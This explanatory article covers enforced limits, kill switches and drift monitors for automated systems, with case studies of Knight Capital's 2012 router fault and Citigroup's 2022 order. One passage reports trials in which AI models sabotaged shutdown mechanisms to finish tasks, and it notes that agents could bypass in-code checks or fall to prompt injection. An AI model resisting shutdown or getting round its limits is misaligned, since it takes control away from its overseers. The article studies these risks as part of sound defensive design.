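# Bounded Authority and Kill Switches in Automated Decision Systems

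## What limits, stop mechanisms and drift monitors do

An automated decision system is a computer program that turns information into actions, with little or no human review of each one. Trading programs send orders to exchanges, pricing programs make offers on houses, and hospital software raises alarms about patients. AI agents, which use an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, edit databases and spend money. Organisations try to limit the damage such programs can do in three ways. They give a program bounded authority, which means that they decide in advance what it may do without a person's approval and use software outside the program to enforce that limit. They keep a way to stop it. They also watch for model drift, a change in the model, its inputs or the relation it learned that makes its test results a poor guide to how it performs now.

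Much of the practical detail about these controls comes from securities trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on them for brokers in 2010, and the European Union later adopted its own.

### From input to action

In a hypothetical online shop, a program handles refund claims. The input is a claim with an order number, a photograph and the customer's history. A model estimates whether the claim is genuine, and the program then makes its decision, a refund of $50. For the action, the program sends an instruction to a payment service, which moves the money. Weeks later, the shop may learn whether the customer was honest.

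A limit checks a decision before it takes effect. A component separate from the model compares the proposed action, such as a refund, with a rule and either passes it on or refuses it. Trading firms often build this component into the gateway that sends out their orders. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms and found that at many of them, an order that breached a control could not get past the firm's own server.

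A monitor measures the system's inputs, decisions or results, but prevents nothing on its own. A stop intervenes directly, either by halting the program or by revoking the credential (the password, key or token) that lets it use the payment service.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs firms that trade by algorithm, has the same layout. Firms must check orders before submitting them, run live alerts during trading, and reconcile their records afterwards to see what risk they have actually taken on.

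### Limits and blocks

A per-action limit is a ceiling on the size or consequence of any single action. An aggregate limit is a ceiling on the total of all actions over a stated period, whatever the size of each. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose both for agents that deal with customers and write them as two inequalities. If v(a) is the value of an action a, the agent may act alone only when

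v(a) ≤ κ,

and the sum of v(a) over all its actions in the last stretch of time Δ must stay at or below a second ceiling, K. For the shop, κ might be $200 and K might be $5,000, with Δ at one hour.

The second inequality is needed because the first does not stop many small actions from adding up. For example, 400 refunds of $50 would each pass the per-action test, even though they total $20,000, an amount the test would reject as a single refund. US law has required both kinds of check since the SEC's rule took effect. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would breach an aggregate credit or capital threshold, as well as orders whose individual price or size appears wrong. SEC staff gave speed as a reason for the controls in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), since errors in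 automated processes "can rapidly compound".

Adding up actions across systems is hard because one component has to see them all. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, criticizes firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance for relying on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together. Ten refund programs with a $5,000 ceiling each can together refund $50,000, even if no one chose that total. If all ten run on the same underlying model, they may well go wrong within the same hour.

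Controls also differ in whether the operator can override them. A hard block rejects an action, and the person or system that proposed it cannot override the rejection. A soft block is a warning that the operator can dismiss. A transaction can still go ahead after a hard block if a separate party approves it. Aldridge and Krawciw, for example, would send any refund above the per-action ceiling to a human approver rather than let the program that proposed it decide. They would also have people outside the agent's development team set and review the ceiling. Similarly, the SEC's rule requires a broker, with narrow exceptions, to keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot raise his own limit.

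### Instructions and enforced limits

A shop that uses an AI agent can instead write the ceiling into the model's instructions, which looks easier. For example, the instructions could include "Never pay out more than $5,000 in an hour."

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, explains how removing a permission differs from giving an instruction. An instruction is part of the model's input, so it makes a bad action less likely but doesn't block the action if the model proposes it anyway. Removing a permission limits what the agent can carry out. An agent without access to email cannot send email, however it interprets its instructions.

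The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model emits only text. When a user asks it to send an email, it produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries the request out. People can restrain that program by conventional means, such as closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces.

Perez reports 2025 work in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down, running more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above anything a user types. The set-ups were contrived, and Perez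 notes that they give no rate for ordinary use. Still, an instruction that can fail this often in a laboratory is a poor substitute for a limit.

Developers often put checks inside the agent's own code, but Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent that can write code can in principle bypass them. Other developers have a second AI model enforce the limits, which deserves similar suspicion. The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) does not count a system as deterministic if a language model generates its enforcement code, because the model can vary from run to run and is open to prompt injection, hostile text that an attacker plants in material the model reads. A fixed comparison of two numbers does not vary between runs and is not open to prompt injection.

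A permission check that looks at one step at a time is also blunt. It will let an agent read a confidential database and let it send an email, but it cannot detect that sending the email after reading the database may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want rules that take into account the agent's whole sequence of earlier actions. An aggregate limit is about the simplest such rule, because it carries a running total from one action to the next.

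### Stopping, and what a stop leaves behind

A kill switch halts a running system and prevents further actions. Either a person or software can trigger it. A circuit breaker is an automatic pause that begins when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a share price or the number of refunds in an hour, crosses a set threshold.

A stop mechanism does not undo what a system has already done. The European trading rule requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its *unexecuted* orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, likewise describes a power to withdraw outstanding orders from any or all trading venues. Once an order is executed, the firm holds a position that it may have to unwind at a loss. Cancelling the remaining orders also takes preparation. The European Commission requires each firm to know which algorithm, trader or client is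 responsible for every order, because a firm without that record cannot identify the orders it needs to withdraw.

Actions in flight have left the program but not yet taken effect, which puts them between a finished trade and an order that can still be cancelled. An AI agent can leave many of them, including tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. A halt does not by itself deal with these, and Perez notes that a clean stop has to close each one in turn.

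The fallback state is the condition in which a stop leaves the system, including who or what takes over the work. Perez's example of a bad one is a chemical plant with its power cut. The running process holds heat and pressure in check, so cutting the power can cause the release that the operators feared. They have to shut the plant down in a fixed order instead. Software has milder versions of this problem. Aldridge and Krawciw consider an agent that screens payments for fraud. They choose human review as the fallback, because declining every doubtful payment would hurt honest customers and approving them all would defeat the purpose of screening. This is sensible if enough reviewers are available, but a program that handles 40 claims a minute would need 120 of them if each claim takes a person three minutes.

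### A simple model of loss

Suppose a software update makes the shop's program pay refunds that it ought to refuse, 40 of them a minute at $50 each. What the fault costs depends on how long it runs:

loss = loss per minute × (detection time + decision time + halting time) + actions in flight

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until someone notices a problem. Decision time runs from then until someone with the authority orders a stop, and halting time runs from that order until the program stops. Together, these three make up the stopping time. The last term is the cost of actions that the program sent out before it stopped and that still take effect.

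The fault costs $2,000 a minute. Suppose a clerk notices it after 20 minutes, the managers take 8 more to agree that it is a fault and not a busy afternoon, and an engineer takes 2 to shut the program down. The fault then lasts 30 minutes and costs $60,000. If another 120 refunds are waiting at the payment service and nobody can recall them, they add $6,000.

Two thirds of the $60,000 is lost before anyone detects the problem. Only $4,000 is lost while the kill switch takes effect, although the switch gets most of the attention. An enforced ceiling of $5,000 an hour limits the loss far more effectively because it takes effect after 2.5 minutes, on the hundredth refund, before anyone at the shop has noticed the problem.

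| Control at the shop | Minutes of wrong payments | Loss, leaving out actions in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Manual stop only | 20 + 8 + 2 = 30 | $60,000 |
| Manual stop that takes effect instantly | 20 + 8 = 28 | $56,000 |
| $5,000 ceiling that only raises an alarm | 2.5 + 8 + 2 = 12.5 | $25,000 |
| $5,000 ceiling that blocks | 2.5 | $5,000 |

A per-action limit of $200 would change none of these figures.

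The ceiling counts good refunds along with bad ones. If honest claims have already used $3,000 of the hour's allowance, a fault reaches the ceiling after one minute, and the system then refuses honest customers too. A ceiling that resets on the clock hour can let through $5,000 just before eleven and another $5,000 just after. The rolling window that Aldridge and Krawciw specify closes this gap. But even a rolling ceiling only slows the losses from a fault, so someone still has to intervene. If nobody does, the fault can pay out $5,000 an hour, or $50,000 over a ten-hour night.

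The formula also assumes a steady rate of loss. Real faults can accelerate, and SEC staff warn that one firm's errors can spread to others trading in the same markets. An agent may also delete a customer database with a single command. In that case the stopping time hardly matters, because the damage is done before anyone can use the switch, and only a limit applied before the command runs can help.

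### Drift

A fault that costs $2,000 a minute shows up in the accounts fairly soon, but drift may not. The shop's model learned from past claims how a claim's features, x, relate to whether the claim was genuine, y. Two things in the world can then change.

Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x). For example, the shop starts to sell furniture, and claims arrive about goods that were rare in the model's training data. A photograph of the damage may still be as good evidence as it was before, but the model has had few examples of broken furniture to learn from. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x). Claims look the same as they did last year, but fraudsters have learned which sort of photograph gets them paid, and a type of claim that used to be genuine 95 times in 100 is now genuine 60 times in 100.

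Data drift and concept drift need different monitors. The shop can detect data drift by comparing this week's claims with those the model learned from. Concept drift may leave the claims looking the same, so the shop has to wait for outcomes to detect it. In payment fraud, outcomes arrive with chargebacks, the reversals of payments that cardholders dispute. Aldridge and Krawciw put that delay at weeks. They also describe what they call policy drift, in which retraining changes the model's behaviour. A supplier's upgrade to a component can have a similar effect without triggering an alert at the firm that uses it.

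Slow drift can cost as much as a sudden fault. A model that loses $1 a minute for six weeks loses $60,480, about as much as the refund fault cost in half an hour. Because the model loses only $60 an hour, it never reaches the $5,000 ceiling.

### Questions to put to each case

Even a simple stop button works only if someone presses it. Perez recounts how a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, on February 27, 2026, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had a marked red button that anyone may press and that works at once. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with the hazard in plain view for nearly all of that time, but none pressed the button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

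The same questions fit an escalator, a trading program and an AI agent:

- What did the limits cover, and did they cap each action or the total?
- Who noticed the failure, and from what evidence?
- Who could stop the system, and did those people know that they could?
- How long did it take, from the first wrong action to the last?
- What state did the stop leave behind, and who took over the work?

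## Knight Capital's order router, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a stockbroker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs began to buy and sell shares that no customer had ordered. It ran for about 45 minutes, left the firm with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and cost it more than $460 million. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them, but they are detailed enough for a reader to trace the fault step by step.

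### A flag with two meanings

Knight called its order router SMARS. Other parts of the firm's trading platform passed it a customer's order, the "parent", and it sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until it had filled the parent. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for instance, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each.

An order router has to count the shares it trades, or it will keep trading after the customer's order (the parent order) is filled. Power Peg, an older function in Knight's router, had a counter that added up these shares and stopped the run when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence for use in another application, which left Power Peg without a working counter. Knight did not retest the old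 code, presumably because nobody expected to run it again.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's upcoming Retail Liquidity Program, a trading scheme for small investors' orders. The router chose which function to run by reading a flag, a yes-or-no marker on the incoming order. For the new program, Knight's developers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. They planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" could only mean the new program.

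Reusing the flag was safe only if all eight servers received the new code. From July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. On that server, setting the flag to "yes" still activated Power Peg. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The scheme opened on August 1. Seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the market filled earlier ones, because there was no counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full but did not pass this to the router. That morning, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders from customers into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 executions per parent order and roughly 1,500 per second.

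The trades covered 397 million shares, so the average execution was for about 99 shares, which is an ordinary size. A per-action limit on order size would have allowed nearly all of them, just as the refund shop's $200 limit allowed every $50 refund.

By the end, Knight had a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which it had to sell. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, where it had sold shares it did not own and had to buy them back. The trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

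### Why the existing controls did not act

Knight's customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders in-house all checked for erroneous orders. But these checks came before the router, and the 212 parent orders were valid when they reached them. The error arose afterward. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control at the router's exit, and gave the example of comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If 1,000 shares go in and 50,000 come out, a program can detect the error by subtraction, without any information about Power Peg.

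The earliest warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began responding to orders for pre-market trading with automated emails that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

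The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole event by making these messages part of its monitoring. That conclusion relies partly on hindsight, since a notice that a function unused for nine years is disabled may look like good news to someone skimming an inbox. The SEC also does not say how many such messages were sent on an ordinary day, which would show how much these stood out. Still, the emails named the router and the function that would fail, and Knight had 89 minutes to look into them.

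The router also had a price cap, which blocked purchases at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer and sales at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, measured when the router received the parent order. The cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, in which an exchange sets the day's first price, and all 212 orders were of that kind. Even if the cap had applied, it would have been a weak defence because it limited the price per share but not the number of shares. Power Peg could have kept buying indefinitely as long as the price stayed within the limit.

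Knight came closest to the right control with a $2 million limit on an account it called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, so surplus shares from a malfunctioning router would end up there. The limit applied to the gross position, which adds long and short holdings together instead of offsetting them. This was the right measure because Knight's long and short positions on August 1 differed by only $350 million, and a net figure would have hidden most of the problem. But Knight had not connected the account to any automated control that could block orders, so the router kept trading after the position exceeded the limit.

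A connected limit would have acted very quickly. The average rate at which the positions grew follows from the totals:

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

The actual rate probably varied, and the fault may have started slowly. Even at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would have blocked the router after about eight seconds.

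A $2 million ceiling might have been too tight for a firm of Knight's size to enforce, since normal trading on a busy morning could also have reached it. The SEC does not say how often the account exceeded that amount. Even a very loose ceiling would have prevented most of the loss, though, if smaller positions had lost money at the same rate as the final one, about 7 cents on the dollar.

| Ceiling that blocks new orders | Time to reach it at the average rate | Approximate loss |
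|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None, as on August 1 | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, because a smaller position moves prices less and costs less to unwind. The firm was also capable of implementing blocks of this sort. The SEC noted in 2013 that Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, which took effect when losses passed a limit.

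Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades took place. It generated no automated alerts about the firm's exposure. It also didn't display limits, so viewers had to remember that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million to notice that the account had exceeded it. PMON lagged when volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

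Even so, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. In the refund shop, two thirds of the loss came before anyone noticed the problem, but people with authority at Knight noticed it almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and trying to do it.

### The rollback that spread the fault

The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the new ones. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause in the live system while the router kept sending orders.

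In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rolling back to the last working version is a common response to a bad software release, and the team had reason to suspect the new code because the trouble had begun on the first morning it was in use.

The rollback made things worse because it reversed only part of Knight's change. The team removed the new code from the servers, but orders for the exchange's program kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", which was the other part of the change. On the seven servers that no longer had the new code, "yes" now triggered Power Peg again, so the fault could run on eight servers instead of one. The old version had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag.

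A rollback stops a fault only if the earlier version is safe with current inputs. It also depends on a correct diagnosis, which Knight's team did not have. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whether the cause was the new code, the old code or something else, so it would have required no diagnosis.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no supervisory procedures for significant incidents in general. The SEC wrote that the firm needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system". The SEC does not explain why nobody disconnected the router sooner. One plausible reason is that it carried at least 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. An engineer who disconnected it would have left many customers with unfilled orders, and would have had to act on their own authority without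 being sure of the fault. But the fault cost about $10 million a minute on average. If a written rule had required staff to disconnect the router after two minutes of unexplained growth in the 33 Account, the loss would have been on the order of $20 million.

### What the reviews missed

Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011. It ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks continued using the test data to generate live price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, but Knight did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

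Before the SEC's new market access rule took effect in 2011, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The assessment consisted largely of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. PMON would pass such a test because it displayed positions as designed. The assessment did not consider that PMON could not block an order, or what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its Market Abuse Unit, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed and what would limit the harm.

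Until July 2012, Knight's written description of its controls also left out the trading desk that had lost the $7.5 million. In March 2012 the chief executive signed an annual certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He had not noticed that the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied.

### The American rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which applied to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Brokers had to comply with part of the rule by July 14, 2011, and with the rest by November 30. It had been fully in force for eight months when Power Peg started.

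The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to cap total exposure, check the price and size of each order, and reject orders that appear to be duplicates. Where checking single orders is not enough, the broker must also apply its price and size checks "over a short period of time." Several of these controls would have stopped Power Peg. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, under 3 percent of what the fault had already cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

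The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and "appropriate" thresholds but lets the firm choose the numbers. It does not mention kill switches or software installation. The SEC treated Knight's missed server and its lack of incident procedures as breaches of the general duty to manage the risks of market access. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that these findings resembled the requirements of Regulation SCI, a separate set of rules on critical technology that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

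### The European standards

In July 2016, the European Commission adopted a regulation on algorithmic trading that is usually called RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6). It specifies particular controls, whereas the American rule mostly specifies outcomes.

| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders beyond price or size parameters | Price collars, maximum order values and maximum order volumes |
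| Totals | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm | Market and credit risk limits, and a cap on messages to trading venues |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of executed trades to surveillance staff | Live monitoring by the trader and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds |
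| Stopping | No specific requirement | Power to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and a plan for shutdown |
| Software changes | No specific requirement | Preset limits before deployment, and a review before any material change |
| Annual check | Documented review and a certificate from the chief executive | Self-assessment, validation report and stress tests |

The throttle on repeated executions in RTS 6 fits Knight's fault most closely. It counts how many times an algorithmic strategy has been applied, and after a preset number it disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The system stops without anyone having to diagnose the fault or decide to shut it down.

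The European Commission also requires firms to count every order toward their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. Some trading groups at Knight lacked this safeguard because their position limits ignored orders still waiting in the market. At 1,500 executions a second, a limit that counts only completed trades always lags behind the true exposure.

The kill function in RTS 6 cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would have done little by itself on August 1. The router would have sent new child orders after each cancellation, so Knight had to stop the router. RTS 6's business continuity rules require firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly markets, and for managing the remaining orders and positions. Firms must test these arrangements every year. They must also have a written policy on using the kill function, which is the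 guidance that Knight's engineers lacked. Their systems must generate alerts when their algorithms trigger a trading venue's circuit breaker.

For the annual self-assessment, a firm's risk managers review its algorithms, approval procedures and continuity plans, and write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. PMON, which fell behind under heavy volume, might well have failed such a test.

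A self-assessment can still turn into an inventory like Knight's. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6. This makes it hard to skip a requirement, but it does not by itself lead anyone to ask how a particular router could fail.

### Recent supervision and enforcement

ESMA published the briefing in February 2026. It is not binding and explains the existing standards without adding to them. It draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls by ESMA and national regulators. The Nordic flash crash of 2022, in which a Citigroup trader overrode warnings on a mistaken $444 billion order, prompted the review. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust".

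One passage in the ESMA briefing describes Power Peg's fault almost exactly, though without naming Knight. Some firms slice a parent order into child orders and apply their limits only to each child. ESMA considers this inadequate and expects firms to check the running total of the child orders against the size of the parent, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot keep trading. ESMA was still explaining this to European firms more than thirteen years after Knight's loss. The standards also cover a router like Knight's, because the briefing counts software that slices orders as algorithmic trading, though not software that only chooses where to send them.

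ESMA lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Similarly, Knight changed how Power Peg worked when it moved the counter in 2005, and did not test the result.

RTS 6 also remains part of UK law, and the FCA assessed compliance with it in a 2025 review of ten trading firms. The law firm Linklaters reports in *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* that compliance varied significantly between firms and that some policies were out of date. Governance had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, but the FCA still found material weaknesses in testing and compliance oversight. The FCA obtained attestations from two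 firms to ensure they made progress, according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

It is difficult to say how many accidents the rules have prevented, because an order that a firm blocks leaves no public trace. Failures are easier to find. On October 23, 2019, eight years after the American rule took effect, three algorithms at GTS Securities generated 635 erroneous orders that reached the market, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*. That is far fewer than Knight's millions. The rule may explain some of the difference, but a single comparison cannot show that it does.

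FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* reports that FINRA fined another broker, SogoTrade, $75,000 because it had lacked adequate controls against erroneous orders since January 2018 and had carried out no proper annual review through December 2024. FINRA based its charges on the same paragraphs of the rule that the SEC had used against Knight.

Some firms have limits that are too loose to have any effect. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary by the regulatory news service FindKnowDo, lists unreasonable capital and credit thresholds among the findings of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which has a section on market access. Because firms choose their own numbers, a broker can connect a limit to its order flow, as Knight failed to do, and still set it too high to block anything.

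One broker set a volume control so high that it reacted only when an order exceeded 500 percent of a stock's average daily volume, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The broker later cut the figure to 30 percent. It also had no system for reviewing cases where its traders overrode soft blocks. Its predecessor had settled charges over the same two faults with four regulatory bodies in September 2023, and had told them that it had fixed the faults or was fixing them. The exchange Nasdaq Texas found that the faults remained, and fined the broker $85,000 in a settlement.

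## Citigroup's $444 billion order and the overridden warnings, 2022

Unlike Knight Capital's most useful limit, the limits at Citigroup's London trading firm were connected to its orders in 2022, but a trader could dismiss most of them with a click. On May 2, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks removed more than half of it, but the trader overrode the other warnings. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

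Two British regulators fined the firm and published detailed accounts of the morning in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

### From 8:54 to 9:10

The trader's desk sold clients products that track share prices and hedged its own risk by trading the shares. That morning it needed to sell a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

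PTE accepts the size of a basket in either of two fields, one for dollars and one for units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so PTE created sell orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so PTE used a default price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value, but the trader did not check them. A blank field would have been safer than a default that produced a believable number.

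At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warning messages, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list meant scrolling through 39 more screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

One soft block applied to the whole basket and had a threshold of $100 million. Its warning, at the bottom of the list, should have shown the basket's total value. But a data feed failure that impaired two separate checks had left price data missing, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found.

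A second, short pop-up required final confirmation and showed the total value of the orders that the hard blocks had not stopped, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK".

PTE passed the orders to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, where an algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, but the screen showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

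Citigroup lost $48 million on the order, which took just under 14 minutes to stop. More than ten of those minutes passed before the trader noticed the error, by chance, while checking something else.

### What each layer stopped

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
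| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The first two layers blocked $255 billion in orders. That total includes seven orders, worth $7 billion, that CitiSmart rejected for reasons other than size, because data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday.

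Four controls in CitiSmart suspended most of the remaining orders. One control, which halted sales of a stock once its price had moved 15 percent, suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

The firm sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion, partly because the trader had picked an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. The trader had not chosen it as a safety measure, and a faster algorithm could have caused far more damage in the same 14 minutes.

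### The missing limit on the basket

PTE had two hard blocks, which rejected any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Because both were per-action limits, a basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have reached almost $698 billion without triggering the dollar limit.

In May 2013, Citigroup gave its New York desk a hard block on the total value of a basket. By 2022 the block's ceiling was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the mistaken order. Citigroup never added this block to the European version of PTE. The FCA found that it would have cancelled every order in the basket. A hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume would also have cancelled them all, but in Europe Citigroup applied that block only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

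The gap lasted nine years. According to the PRA, Citigroup tested the controls in each system separately and did not follow an order through all the systems. Like Knight's assessment of its own controls, these tests were unlikely to reveal that a control was missing.

The firm also had warnings that traders were dismissing the pop-ups. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the European business was monitoring overrides of soft blocks in PTE. That November, another trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up with a genuine warning. A software update had put price limits on the wrong orders, and the firm suffered a minor loss. Traders often got the pop-up because of problems with market data, the trader explained, so they had good reason to think it usually meant nothing.

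### Alerts that nobody escalated

CitiSmart generated 284 alerts within six seconds of receiving the basket, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts were fast enough, but nobody escalated them. The desk that normally watched them had been one person short for a year, and it had handed the job to another desk at 8:48 because of planned leave. Staff on the covering desk spent the next minutes answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching newswires for the cause, while the alerts were in the desk's own monitoring system.

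A second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

Firms filter alerts because staff can't read them all, but this filter removed nearly all the evidence of how large the problem was. Grouping the alerts would have worked better, because one message about $189 billion of orders from a single trader would have been hard to mistake for routine business.

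### Fines and repairs

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

Citigroup changed its limits within two weeks of the incident. It added a $4 billion hard block on European baskets and extended the 95 percent volume block to orders sent through CitiSmart. It also cut the ceiling on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price-move threshold to 5 percent. The basket limit was the important addition, because 349 orders of $250 million would still total $87 billion. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a basket 50 times too large would fall below the limit, and the firm would again depend largely on soft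 warnings.

In July 2022 the PRA ordered an independent review. The reviewer found that Citigroup had acted to prevent a similar incident, but judged its testing of algorithms inadequate.

### How people answer AI agents' permission requests

Many AI agents rely on the same kind of confirmation. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

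Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better test is to give people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

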